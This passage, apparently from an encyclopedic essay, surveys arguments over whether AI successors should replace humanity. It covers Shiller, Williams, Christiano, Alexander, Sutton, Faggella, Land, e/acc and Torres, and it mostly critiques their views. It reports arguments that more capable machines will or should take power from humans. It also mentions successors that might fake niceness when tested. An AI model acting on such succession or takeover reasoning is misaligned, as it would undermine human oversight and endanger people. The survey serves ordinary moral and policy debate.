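Whether a ban would require a totalitarian government depends on what the government has to watch. Many countries forbid the cloning of human beings without having become police states, and nobody has shown that a cloned person exists. But few people badly want a clone, whereas many would want a drug that cured cancer or a machine that did their work. Kurzweil's claim is most convincing for technologies that are cheap, useful and easy to hide, and less convincing for one that needs a power station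 and thousands of specialised chips. A secret laboratory also can't advertise for staff or sell its product openly, so a ban that fails to stop such work may still slow it down for years.

Kurzweil's alternative also has a gap. He hoped that defences would keep ahead of attacks, as antivirus software had mostly done with computer viruses. But he admitted in the same chapter that nothing could protect absolutely against strong AI, his term for machine intelligence that exceeds the human kind, because a greater intelligence could find its way around a lesser one's defences. He relied instead on open, gradual development to fill the machines with human values. If Yudkowsky was right, instilling those values would be the hardest part to get right and the easiest to neglect.

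Hanson had offered a different argument against delay in 1994. He thought a ban on uploading would last only until some country broke it, and computers would keep improving in the meantime. The first few dozen uploads could then run very fast and copy themselves very cheaply, so billions of their copies might fill almost every job before anyone else could compete. Delay would therefore make the change more sudden and more unequal. This is a good reason not to delay one technology while the ones that support it keep improving, but a weaker reason not to slow both. It also leaves out what people could do with the extra time, such as spreading the ownership of shares, which Hanson thought would decide whether ordinary people gained or lost.

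None of these writers had seen a serious attempt to restrain advanced AI. The pauses and agreements of the 2020s offer more direct evidence about whether people can refuse to develop it than the examples of biological weapons and human cloning do.

### De Garis's war between builders and opponents

Hugo de Garis, who worked on building artificial brains, thought some people would try to refuse superintelligent machines and that the attempt would lead to the worst war in history. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he predicted a split over "artilects", his word for machines with godlike intelligence, between "Cosmists", who would see building them as humanity's highest purpose, and "Terrans", who would see it as a risk of extinction that nobody had the right to take. Since the Terrans would believe that everyone's life was at stake, they would be willing to kill to stop the Cosmists, and they would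 have to strike before the artilects existed. De Garis expected billions of deaths, probably in the second half of the twenty-first century. He sympathized with both sides but wanted the artilects built.

He got the figure partly by extending the rising death tolls of major wars from the Napoleonic Wars to the Second World War. A handful of wars is a poor basis for a trend, and no war since 1945 has come close to continuing it. People are also unlikely to divide cleanly into his two camps. Most would want some of the machines and fear others, or change their minds when a parent fell ill, and this gives politicians room to bargain. Hanson had made a related point about violence between uploads and ordinary people. He argued that short people could in principle kill all the tall people tonight, but don't, partly because some of their best friends are tall. He thought war was more likely between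 groups that lived apart, so he advised against banishing uploads to space or the seas.

Butler's Erewhonians fought a war of this kind, and the opponents of machines won. De Garis's forecast leaves the outcome open. If the Terrans are strong enough to start a war over the artilects, they may also be strong enough to win it, or to obtain a settlement that limits what the Cosmists build.

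## Whether replacing humanity could be morally right (2006–2025)

De Garis expected people to fight a war over whether to build machines greater than themselves. The best-known real quarrel on the subject took place at Elon Musk's 2013 birthday party. According to Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, as summarised by Fox Business in *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*, Musk argued that AI systems might replace humans entirely unless people put safeguards in place. Larry Page, then the head of Google, called him a speciesist, and Musk answered that he was pro-human.

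*Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist'*, in International Business Times, followed The New York Times in placing the argument at Musk's 44th birthday, in the Napa Valley in 2015. Musk also dated it to 2015 when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI in April 2026. Fortune (2026) quotes him as telling the jury that OpenAI exists because Page called him a "specieist". In an earlier interview, which Fortune (2023) reported, he had described late-night talks at Page's house in Palo Alto, so the two men may have had the same argument several times. None of these accounts comes from Page, and Musk had a reason to present OpenAI's founding as a defence of humanity, since the company's lawyer was telling the jury that he had simply lost a power struggle.

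The insult came from the debate about animals, in which the British psychologist Richard Ryder coined "speciesism" around 1970. Peter Singer made the term famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). *Science and Speciesism* recounts that he defined it there as a bias towards the interests of one's own species and against those of others. Singer was writing about creatures that already existed, such as hens and laboratory monkeys. The digital minds Page hoped for did not exist, so Musk wasn't harming any of them by preferring humans. Whether it would be wrong to prevent such minds from ever existing is a harder question.

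### Shiller's case for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argued that humanity should make way for artificial beings if they could have much better lives. Unlike some later advocates, such as the computer scientist Richard Sutton, he did not claim that the change was bound to come. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that match human minds in every way that matters morally, including consciousness.
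2. They will be able to leave out the traits that make human lives go badly, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.
3. Artificial beings could therefore have much better lives than humans.
4. Resources are finite, and the land, energy and effort that support humans would do more good if they supported artificial beings.
5. When people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who will exist.
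6. Humanity could die out gently, at a comparatively low cost to the people alive at the time.
7. Humanity should therefore bring about its own extinction and leave its resources to artificial successors.

The conclusion is milder than it sounds. Shiller rules out force and suicide, and he doesn't say anyone should stop a couple from having a baby. He imagines each generation being much smaller than the one before, until the last humans grow old in the company of their artificial descendants. He calls this the "good and decent thing" for the species to do but leaves open whether it is a duty. In a footnote, however, he says it is about as plausible that people should end all animal life on Earth, because wild animals suffer so much.

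Shiller takes premises 1 and 2 for granted and focuses mostly on premise 5. He starts with the non-identity problem. Burning coal today changes who meets whom, and so which children are born. The people alive in 2200 would not otherwise have existed, so if their lives are worth living, the coal has not made any of them worse off. Yet most people think it is wrong to get rich by giving future generations much worse lives. Shiller concludes that what matters is how well off future people are, whoever they turn out to be. If that is a reason not to choose worse lives for them, he sees no good way to deny that it is also a reason to choose better ones. He adds that nearly every large policy does both good and harm in the far future, so people who counted only the harm could hardly do anything.

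One could resist the argument by saying that each generation owes the next only a decent start. Parents who leave their children a sound house do not wrong them by not leaving a palace. Premise 5 also leads to the conclusion only if the machines count as humanity's future generations, and much of the later dispute is about whether they do.

Shiller answers several objections himself. Some people say struggle and failure give human lives depth. He replies that designers could give machines whatever imperfections make a life better, and that humans are unlikely to have ended up with the ideal amount by luck. Nobody teaches children to mismanage money so that being solvent will mean more to them later. Other people would rather cure humanity's faults than replace humanity, but he thinks starting afresh will probably be easier than repairing a body that did not evolve to be easy to fix. He tells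 those who value variety that machines could differ from each other far more than people do, and that a few small communities of humans could be kept, much like Bernal's human zoo.

Only some of the premises depend on adding up welfare, meaning how well lives go. Premises 1, 2 and 6 are about what is possible and what it would cost. Premise 5 depends on it being better for happier people to exist in place of less happy ones. It doesn't depend on more happy people being better than fewer, so someone who cares only about average welfare can accept it. Premise 4 depends most on total welfare. Shiller points out that human bodies need farmland and living space, so machines could make the same resources go much further. That is a reason to replace people only if more good lives are better than fewer.

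Some reasons to create artificial minds don't involve sums. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that artificial offspring could make people's lives more meaningful, partly because humanlike lives would continue in the universe after those people died. Moravec took the same comfort in his mind children. Danaher's argument gives people a reason to create artificial offspring, but not to stop having human children.

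### Ten billion humans or a trillion machines

Suppose that humanity would number 10 billion, each with a welfare of 1, and that the same resources could instead run a trillion digital minds with a welfare of 2 each. The numbers are invented. On a total view, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, humanity is worth 10 billion units. The machines are worth 2 trillion if they are conscious and nothing if they are not. If p is the chance that they are conscious, replacement has the higher expected total when

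2,000,000,000,000 × p > 10,000,000,000

p > 0.005, or 0.5%

On the total view, someone who is 99% sure that the machines would feel nothing should therefore favour replacing humanity with them, even though she expects that nobody would then feel anything. With a quadrillion machines, a 0.0005% chance that they feel anything would be enough. Defenders of the total view can correctly reply that people have poor intuitions about large numbers. But many people will see this result as a reason to distrust any theory that lets a huge population make up for a tiny probability.

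The sum also assumes that a conscious machine would be happy. If its welfare were equally likely to be −2 or 2, the expected gain from creating it would be zero, however likely it was to be conscious.

An average view ranks outcomes by welfare per mind, so the number of machines that replace humanity doesn't matter. Replacement is better when 2p is greater than 1, so the machines must be more than 50% likely to be conscious, assuming that a world without conscious minds scores zero. If the machines were certain to be conscious and could live alongside humans, the average would be about 1.99 with humans and 2 without them. The average view would then favour letting humanity die out to raise the average by a hundredth of a unit, which is a reason to doubt the view.

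A person-affecting view holds that an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for somebody. A machine that is never built is not worse off for it. If replacement lowered the welfare of 10 billion living people by 0.1 units each, perhaps because they had wanted grandchildren, the total loss would be a billion units. The trillion new lives would not offset any of that loss, so replacement would be the worse outcome even if the machines were certain to be conscious.

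This view also has problems. It gives no reason to mind extinction if everyone alive is content to be in the last generation. A strict version also can't explain what is wrong with leaving a ruined climate to people who would not have existed without the ruin, which is Shiller's starting case. And its conclusion changes once the machines exist, because switching them off to make room for human children would then be worse for the machines.

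*If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) examines whether, and why, extinction caused by a machine with the wrong values would be bad. The answer depends heavily on how it happened. A machine that killed everyone next year would cut short more than eight billion lives, which is enough to condemn it on most moral views. The views differ on cases where nobody dies early, which is why Shiller needs premise 6.

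Someone who believes in rights could accept all the totals and still reject replacement. A surgeon may not kill one patient and use his organs to save five others, and humans may likewise have a right not to be displaced, however well their successors would live. Such a right would rule out replacement by force or trickery. But people can waive their rights, and Shiller asks only for a replacement that people choose. A voluntary replacement would probably be incomplete, though, because extinction would require practically everyone to agree. If one person in a thousand ignored his advice and those families kept up their numbers, 10 million people would remain, and their descendants could fill the Earth again.

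Coexistence also changes what the total view implies. If humans and machines didn't compete for resources, the two populations together would have 2.01 trillion units of welfare, slightly more than the machines alone, so it would be better to keep the humans. If they did compete, each human would use resources that could run a hundred machines with a combined welfare of 200, and keeping all 10 billion humans would leave nothing for the machines. But if the machines could draw on a thousand times the resources that humans use, for instance by spreading through the solar system, leaving humanity alone would reduce their welfare by only about 0.1%. That is still a loss on the total view, but anyone with the slightest doubt about that view should think it worth accepting to avoid making a terrible mistake.

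Humans and machines living together would raise other moral problems. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2024) argue that if people create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and letting them threaten humanity. Controlling a machine might mean confining it, reading its thoughts or rewriting its wishes, each of which would be a serious wrong if done to a person.

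### Loyalty to one's own kind

The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought people could take humanity's side without making any of these calculations. His lecture "The Human Prejudice" appeared in print in 2006, three years after his death. In a summary he gave beforehand, included in the University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice*, he said that philosophers who compare favouring humans with racism have a deep misconception, which involves trying to "project human attitudes onto the universe".

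In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau analyses and defends Williams's argument. Critics of speciesism reject the religious belief that humans have a special place in creation, but Williams suspected them of keeping part of it, because they write as if there were still a viewpoint outside human life from which humans are no more important than anything else. He thought that no such viewpoint existed and that human activities can be significant or insignificant only from a human point of view. On his view, people can favour humanity because humans matter more to each other, without having to show that humanity matters to the universe.

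Williams tested this on a case much like Shiller's. He imagined benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens who study human history and conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. Some humans might agree and want to help. Williams thought the right question to ask them was which side they were on.

The obvious difficulty is that a white supremacist can ask the same question. Julian Savulescu and Singer both criticised Williams, and Savulescu complained that Williams underestimated how much speciesism resembles racism and sexism. Williams had already answered that racists usually feel they have to give reasons, such as claims about intelligence, and that these reasons are false, whereas people who favour humans seldom offer any reason beyond "she's a human being". This seems correct, but it is a strange defence, because people who are frank about a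 prejudice are still prejudiced.

The teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* make a point that may be more damaging. Someone who denies that humans are more important is also speaking from a human point of view, so the lack of a cosmic point of view favours neither side. If humanism is a form of group loyalty, people still have to work out which group loyalties are acceptable.

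By one test, loyalty permits people to favor their own but not to wrong others. A mother may buy shoes for her own daughter and not for a stranger's, but she may not steal the other girl's shoes. By this standard, people who decline to build successors do nothing wrong, because they have deprived nobody, but loyalty to humans would not excuse tormenting conscious machines.

The comparison with racism survives this test, though. A man who wanted his country's future population to be entirely white, and planned to achieve this without harming anyone, would still be a racist. A defender of humanity has to explain why being human is different from being white. The best explanation is probably that skin colour reveals almost nothing about what a person thinks or loves, while a machine might have no childhood, no fear of death and no interest in other people. This is a good answer, but it makes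 the objection depend on what the machines are like. If a machine did have friends, fears and a sense of humour, critics could object only to its origin and material. *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'* (Patrone, 2013) sets Williams against transhumanists who consider species membership morally irrelevant, and such a machine would be the hardest case for Williams's side.

The AI researcher Nina Panickssery (2025), in *Why I am not a successionist*, accepts this more openly than Williams did. She agrees that a definition of moral value that required biological humans would be hard to justify. She opposes replacement because she prefers her own kind, which she compares to preferring her family. She would not sterilise or kill her relatives to replace them with smarter, kinder and happier people, and she thinks successionists ask her to ignore this preference altogether.

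Panickssery doesn't want humans to stay the same forever. She has no objection to chimpanzees having slowly evolved into humans, and would accept similar changes in future if each generation descended from the one before and had its endorsement. She contrasts this with a case in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The example is not quite fair to Shiller, since the chimpanzees did not agree to be replaced, but it does show that she cares about descent, which a count of good lives leaves out.

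One reader replied that he had a hardwired preference for hurting people who oppose him, and worked hard to set it aside. His example shows that a person can have an urge without endorsing it. Another reader answered that an urge to hurt people wrecks a person's other goals, whereas love of one's family usually doesn't. The first reader said that for him a preference for humans did conflict with other goals, because he also wanted more happiness and more kinds of mind in the world. By this point the two sides no longer disagree about facts or logic. Panickssery's preference is a good reason for her, but it gives people who don't share it no reason to adopt it. She grants this, and hopes to cooperate with the many people who feel as she does.

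The philosophical theory of conservatism comes close to Panickssery's feeling. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* discusses it alongside total and average utilitarianism in a survey of views on whether humanity's survival is valuable. The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a version in which people have reason to preserve valuable things that already exist, even when they could replace them with something somewhat better. On this view, a museum would be wrong to burn a good painting in exchange for a slightly better one. Unlike Panickssery's preference, this reason applies to everybody, but it isn't absolute. A conservative would have to say how much better a trillion machine lives must be to outweigh what exists now.

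### Whether the machines would feel anything

Shiller calls doubt about machine consciousness "a very reasonable stance" and argues only briefly against it. Neurons control what people do, so if artificial parts can do the work of neurons, a machine with enough of them, arranged correctly, would act like a person. He thinks there would then be considerable pressure to believe that it had experiences. The argument is strongest for a machine that copies a brain cell by cell, like the one that replaced Moravec's patient. It is weaker for a language model, which works differently and might write well about grief only because people have written so much about it.

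Scott Alexander (2024), in *Should The Future Be Human?*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, writes that if people are lucky, consciousness comes with information processing, and anything clever enough to outcompete them will be at least as conscious as they are. If they are unlucky, only a few kinds of useful processing are conscious. He notes that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves and that existing AI systems have nothing like them. But since nobody knows what the waves contribute, their absence is weak evidence that these systems aren't conscious.

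People who worry about machines replacing humanity often picture Bostrom's paperclip machine. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* calls this picture a stereotype and disputes the idea that an AI system with values unlike people's is less likely to be conscious. Whether a system is conscious is indeed a separate question from whether it shares human values. Bostrom's fear that machines might lose consciousness because it slowed them down is a different concern.

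Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, report that scientists increasingly take seriously the possibility that AI systems might soon be sentient. Doubt about machine consciousness is therefore a risky basis for opposing replacement on principle, a point Shiller himself makes. Anyone whose only objection is that machines feel nothing would have no objection left if machines turned out to be sentient.

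Uncertainty gives everyone a reason to wait, even people who hold the total view. Suppose the machines in the earlier example have a 10% chance of being conscious, and humanity or its successors will last a thousand generations. The figures below are in billions per generation.

1. Replacing humanity at once is worth 0.1 × 2,000 = 200.
2. Waiting is worth 10 per generation, because only humans exist.
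3. If people then learn whether the machines are conscious, they can replace humanity only if the answer is yes. This is worth 0.1 × 2,000 + 0.9 × 10 = 209.
4. Waiting d generations out of 1,000 is therefore better when 10d + 209(1,000 − d) > 200 × 1,000.
5. This holds when d is less than about 45.

People could spend more than a thousand years studying whether replacing humanity is right, and the delay would still be worthwhile, because they can later reverse a decision to keep humanity going for another century but can't reverse extinction.

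The calculation assumes that study would eventually produce an answer. If Kurzweil was right that no instrument could settle the matter by itself, people might wait 45 generations and know no more than at the start. It also assumes that everyone waits, since a country that postponed the decision would gain little if a company made it first.

### What a successor would have to be like

Several writers take a position between preserving humanity whatever the circumstances and accepting any machine successor. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's post "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?" (2018) considers AI systems that are not trying to do what people want. According to the outline in *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, he distinguished machines that deserve moral concern from those whose wishes people should be glad to see fulfilled. A lonely, furious machine,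 for example, might deserve kindness but make a terrible ruler. He recognised that many people feel they should be happy for their AI descendants whatever they choose. But he thought AI was better compared to powerful corporations, which can be indifferent to people, than to children, and he warned against too much sympathy for it.

Christiano's example of a good successor comes from a thought experiment:

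1. People simulate the Earth on a computer and let evolution run until it produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than their own.
2. They test whether the civilisation is "nice". A nice civilisation, facing a serious risk of extinction, would give control to another one that passed the same test.
3. If it is nice, they show it the real world and hand over control.

He asks that the successors show a kind of reciprocity based on the golden rule, so that they are willing to do for others what people have done for them. They should also be selective, since a civilisation that gave power to anyone who asked might give it to monsters. He does not require them to look human or share human tastes.

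Readers pointed out that predicting how an alien society would behave might be as hard as building an AI system that does what people want, and that clever aliens might realise they were in a test and pretend to be nice. The idea also raises a moral problem, because simulating evolution in enough detail to produce minds like ours could mean repeating hundreds of millions of years of animal pain. Christiano offered it only as a fallback. Even if people knew how to build a successor that was probably good, he would prefer an AI system that did what they wanted, because they could then take their time before doing anything irreversible.

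Alexander's list is closer to ordinary human concerns. He would be more willing to accept AI systems as successors if they were conscious, were clearly many individuals rather than one vast mind, and cared about art, science and philosophy. He expects some of these traits to appear without effort, since even a paperclip maximiser would study physics. An interest in music may not, because he thinks music is probably an accidental by-product of how human brains work.

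He also asks how the successors would come to power. In his example, scientists intercept messages from an alien fleet that plans to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than humans and presumably conscious individuals with hopes and dreams. Alexander bets that even Page would want to defeat them, and he doesn't think this would make Page a speciesist, any more than it was racist for Native Americans to want to survive English colonists. He reasons that the aliens would be violating basic rights to life, liberty and property. Williams had asked which side people were on, but Alexander's principle would equally protect peaceful aliens from a human fleet.

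His conditions are demanding, and he doesn't think machines will meet them by default. He argues that making a successor to be proud of takes the same kind of work as making one that people could trust to decide humanity's fate. Someone who hopes for good machine successors therefore has as much reason as Musk to worry about careless AI development.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith was more concerned with how humans behave towards minds unlike their own. He began his 2024 essay series, "Otherness and control in the age of AGI", with Timothy Treadwell, who loved grizzly bears and lived among them in Alaska until one killed and ate him. Carlsmith wanted people to treat AI systems gently, as beings that may matter morally, without forgetting that they may be dangerous. He also noticed that if a small difference in values is enough to ruin the future, as people who fear AI often assume, then other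 people's values are a threat too, and everyone has a motive to seize control first.

Carlsmith looks for a solution in the practices that let people with different values live together, such as tolerance, respect for boundaries and sharing power. He stresses that a successor should be decent towards those who want different things, and he expects the same of humans. A machine that exterminated people to make better use of their atoms would fail this standard, and so would people who treated every unfamiliar mind as an enemy or a tool. The weakness of this approach is that decency works best when both sides practise it, and people would need to know whether a machine did before they gave it any power.

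An essay from the research group Forethought considers a more limited handover, in which AI systems that reflect well on moral questions make most high-stakes decisions. It discusses worries that such systems might not share people's aims, that the handover could help someone grab power or fix one set of values in place permanently, and that a mixed system of humans and AI might do better. Humans would give up control but go on living and having children, so a person could accept this arrangement and still reject everything Shiller proposed.

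## Who favours machine successors, and what the public thinks (2023–2026)

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, says that humanity should welcome its machine successors. He has probably done more than any philosopher to bring the idea of machine succession to public attention. People in the field take notice of his view because he is a founder of modern reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards, and shared the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing.

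### Sutton's argument in 2023 and 2025

In 2023 Sutton gave a talk in Shanghai called "AI Succession", in which he quoted Moravec's advice to give the machines every advantage and then bow out. He made a similar case in Toronto that year, which Rifat, in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, describes in detail. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers will build minds more capable than human ones, and people will use technology to enhance themselves (a forecast).
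2. It is arrogant to assume that human goals are the best possible ones, and it is unclear who should have the authority to choose goals for AI systems (a judgement).
3. Keeping powerful AI systems as slaves would be wrong (a judgement).
4. People with different goals mostly find ways to live together, and free AI systems could live with people in the same way (a forecast).
5. Humans are not the final or highest beings, so they should prepare for their successors and celebrate them instead of resisting (a judgement).

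Sutton asked only that researchers consider treating some AI systems more like citizens than tools. He didn't want freedom for systems such as self-driving cars.

The forecast of peaceful coexistence is the most doubtful step. People who disagree about religion can live side by side partly because they are about equally strong, need the same things and can call the police. None of this is guaranteed between people and far more capable machines. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president who spoke with Sutton in Toronto, said there were virtually no cases in history of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. But people in New Zealand hunted the moa, a giant flightless bird, to extinction for food, without any hostility towards it.

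In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton gave a shorter argument that succession is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant view of how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

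All four steps are forecasts, even the first, because the lack of a dominant authority has to last until the machines arrive. If each step had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 66%. That would make succession likely, but "inevitable" requires near certainty at every step. The attempts to slow AI development in 2026 test the first step most directly.

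The fourth step is persuasive when the gap in intelligence is as large as the one between humans and chimpanzees. It is less persuasive within a species, since brilliant physicists generally work for politicians. The conclusion is also broader than it first seems, because Sutton predicts succession either to AI or to "augmented humans". He would be right if people with computers in their heads ran the world, or if there were no people left.

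He told Patel that the outcome could be good or bad, and gave his reasons for thinking positively about it. One was that people have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and building intelligence would mean they had succeeded. He also described four great stages of the universe, in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing designed beings. In his view, parents can make intelligent children without understanding how intelligence works, but engineers will understand the minds they design and can therefore change them. He thinks people should be proud of starting this stage.

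The contrast between children and designed minds doesn't fit existing AI systems. Engineers design the training method, but the abilities come out of the training, and researchers then spend years trying to find out how the finished system works. If pride depends on understanding what one has made, it may be too early to take pride in these systems. Sutton's *The future of AI*, a summary of one of his talks, predicts that AI will move from learning from human data to learning continually from experience. A machine that learns most of what it knows from experience is more like a child than like something engineers designed.

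Sutton also said that people can choose whether to see the machines as their offspring or as something alien and horrifying. Patel replied that the Nazis were human too, and that nobody would feel comfortable giving power to a future generation of Nazis just because they were relatives. This is a good answer to the appeal to kinship. Sutton replied that most people have little influence over governments or nuclear weapons, and that he is open to change because he thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad". Both points may be true, but people with little influence over a bad situation still have reason to care who takes control next.

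Near the end of the interview, Sutton said that change should be voluntary, not imposed on people, and called this very important. This is hard to reconcile with his four steps. If succession happens because nobody can make everyone agree to stop, it will happen to many people who never agreed to it. Anyone who takes this condition seriously would have to find out what those people want, and might have to give up succession if they said no.

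Sutton thinks fear is a poor guide to policy. He has asked for AI to be "embraced with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure", and he opposes central control of people or machines for the sake of safety. The Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) quotes him as telling a conference in the city that organisations and people who benefit from the fear of AI have stoked it. Some of them may well have done so, but to show that the fear is exaggerated, he would need to show that the danger is small.

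### Faggella's worthy successor

Dan Faggella, who runs an AI market research firm, is more particular than Sutton about what should come after humanity. He defines a "worthy successor" as an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would prefer that it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. He says it must be conscious and have autopoiesis. In biology, autopoiesis is a living thing's ability to keep producing itself, but Faggella uses the word to mean the ability to keep developing new powers and new kinds of experience.

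Faggella set out his reasoning in a speech that Sigal Samuel reported in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). He argued that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity is a torch that currently carries the flame. He said AI might carry it much further and generate kinds of bliss and moral value that people can't imagine, and concluded that people should consider letting it do so.

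Nobody knows whether a machine can be conscious, so the forecast that AI could spread consciousness is shaky. The view that consciousness matters more than the survival of those who now have it is a value judgement, close to Shiller's. But Faggella's view gives people much more reason for caution than Sutton's does. If the machines that replaced humans felt nothing, consciousness would die out, which by Faggella's own standard might be the worst event in the history of the universe. In a conversation with the writer Robert Wright (2026), Faggella discussed the two traits and succession scenarios to avoid.

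Neither of Faggella's conditions, consciousness and endless inventiveness, concerns how the successor treats people. Christiano wanted successors that would show others the consideration they had received, and Alexander wanted them to respect the rights of whoever was there first. A machine could meet both of Faggella's conditions and still get rid of humanity because it was in the way. Faggella has described the kind of mind he means as "above man as man is above rodents".

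### Land and effective accelerationism

Nick Land, a British philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, predicted a future without humans long before Sutton or Faggella spoke about one, and he did not soften it. "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future", he wrote in his 1994 essay "Meltdown". Land regards capitalism and artificial intelligence as a single process in which markets reward whatever makes production faster and cleverer, the profits fund further improvements, and people are useful only until the process can do without them.

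This forecast resembles Bostrom's fear about competition, but Land welcomes the outcome because he thinks the growth of intelligence is worth having for its own sake. He also rejects Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, because he thinks any mind able to improve itself will come to value its own improvement above whatever goal it started with. Even if he is right, that would not make such a mind good for anyone. The future he favours need not contain any being who enjoys it, so he and Faggella would disagree about the value of a universe of brilliant machines that felt nothing.

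Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began online in 2022. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, wrote under the name Beff Jezos, and he based the movement on thermodynamics. Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, quotes the central passage of its founding text, which makes roughly this argument:

1. Matter supplied with energy tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more energy and turns it into entropy, or disorder.
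2. The universe therefore exponentially favours futures in which matter has become better at doing this.
3. People should acknowledge this process and help to speed it up.

The text derives the word "exponentially" from a real result in physics. Suppose a process produces an amount of entropy σ, measured in units of Boltzmann's constant. Then

probability of the process / probability of its exact reverse = e^σ

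If σ is 10, the process is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse, which is why a broken egg doesn't reassemble itself. But the formula compares a process with its own reverse, while the argument for e/acc depends on comparing two different futures. A library that burns down produces far more entropy this year than one whose books slowly turn yellow, yet most libraries don't burn, because nobody sets fire to them. The physicist Jeremy England, whose work the text cites, studied conditions under which matter adapts to a source of energy. His idea doesn't show that the future that produces the most entropy always comes about.

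The last step is a value judgement, and Hume's complaint about moving from "is" to "ought" without explanation applies to it. If the aim were to produce entropy, burning a library would be better than reading its books.

Verdon has written that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so he does not insist that the future belong to biological beings. But many people who adopt the label want more ordinary things, such as cheaper energy and fewer regulations. Vox counts the investor Marc Andreessen among the movement's powerful supporters because he listed e/acc thinkers as his "patron saints". Yet Andreessen insists in his own manifesto, which Kulveit quotes, that people will always be the masters of technology. Someone who believes that neither expects nor wants machines to take over. Altman's boast to Verdon that "you cannot outaccelerate me" is even weaker evidence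 of support for machine successors, since he could have meant only that OpenAI was moving fast.

### The New York symposium

Faggella also organised gatherings about his idea. *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity's Future* (Today's General Counsel, 2025), summarising a Wired report, describes one with about 100 guests in a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge. Samuel attended another for Vox at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. The organisers admitted her on condition that she name only the keynote speakers she quoted.

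Samuel heard Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, tell the audience that he wanted AI to be a tool that helps humans flourish. Faggella called him brave and said this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. Faggella then argued that trying to preserve the human species as it is would be silly, and the audience applauded loudly. The event drew people from three leading AI companies, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that she says directly shape US government policy.

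She heard the most startling remarks later, over drinks on a hotel balcony, from people she could not name. A biologist wanted AI to work out how to merge with humans and then to control its own evolution. He expected only a select group of people to get through the change. A researcher from a major AI company said it would be all right if no humans survived, because the machines had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them. This is a much weaker version of Moravec's view, since writing can be worth preserving without keeping its authors alive.

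In an essay for The Wall Street Journal, David Price called people with this outlook "cheerful apocalyptics". The name fits the researcher on the balcony well, but it is harder to say how many others it fits. Samuel found that some guests were transhumanists, who want to improve humans and keep some version of them going, and that not everyone accepted the label "AI successionist". Attendance is poor evidence of agreement, since Carson was at the symposium and opposed its whole purpose. Samuel's report shows that the view has supporters inside leading companies, but not what share of their staff hold it or whether it has affected any decision about what to build.

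### Merger, regret and the label "successionist"

Lists of successionist statements often include Altman's 2017 post *the merge* and Elon Musk's remarks about bootloaders. Altman, however, hoped that a merger would save humanity from being a mere bootloader. In August 2014 Musk wrote on Twitter that he hoped humans were not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but that this was unfortunately becoming more probable. In April 2025 he wrote that it increasingly appeared to be true.

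The later post dropped the words that expressed regret, which made it easier to read as approval. But predicting an outcome does not mean recommending it, and Musk has consistently called himself pro-human when discussing his quarrel with Page. He has also said that he founded Neuralink to help humanity merge with AI. Neither man is a successionist if the word means someone who would welcome humanity's replacement.

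Émile Torres thinks this is exactly what is wrong with the word. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, criticises both Samuel's article and a Substack essay by the Swedish statistician Olle Häggström for concentrating on people who want entirely new machines to take over. Many of the most powerful people in Silicon Valley reject that idea, Torres writes, but want humans to turn themselves into digital beings who would then run the world. Torres's argument has four steps:

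1. Some people want autonomous machines to displace humanity, and others want transformed humans to do so.
2. In both cases, ordinary humans would lose all economic and political importance.
3. They would still use land and energy that the new beings could put to other purposes.
4. They would therefore die out, so both groups favour a future that leads to human extinction.

The first two steps are a useful correction, because calling an outcome a merger can hide what happens to those who don't join. Kurzweil had no good answer when Molly said she was afraid of becoming a pet. Torres also mentions that Altman signed up with a company called Nectome to have his brain preserved for later digitisation. His interest in merging is therefore literal, though he could digitise himself without wishing anyone else gone.

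The fourth step is much less secure. Torres asks why posthumans would keep useless people around. They might do so out of affection, because the law requires it, or because it would take only a small share of their resources. People already look after many animals that earn them nothing. But people also drain marshes where animals live when they want the land, so Torres's forecast may come true.

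The people Torres describes hold views that could lead to human extinction. That is a serious charge, but it doesn't show that they want extinction, so it doesn't justify calling all of them "pro-extinctionist". Torres cites an essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that uploaded minds might someday help humanity transcend its physical limits. Torres adds that Amodei would probably never say publicly that the species should die out, but he may not believe that either.

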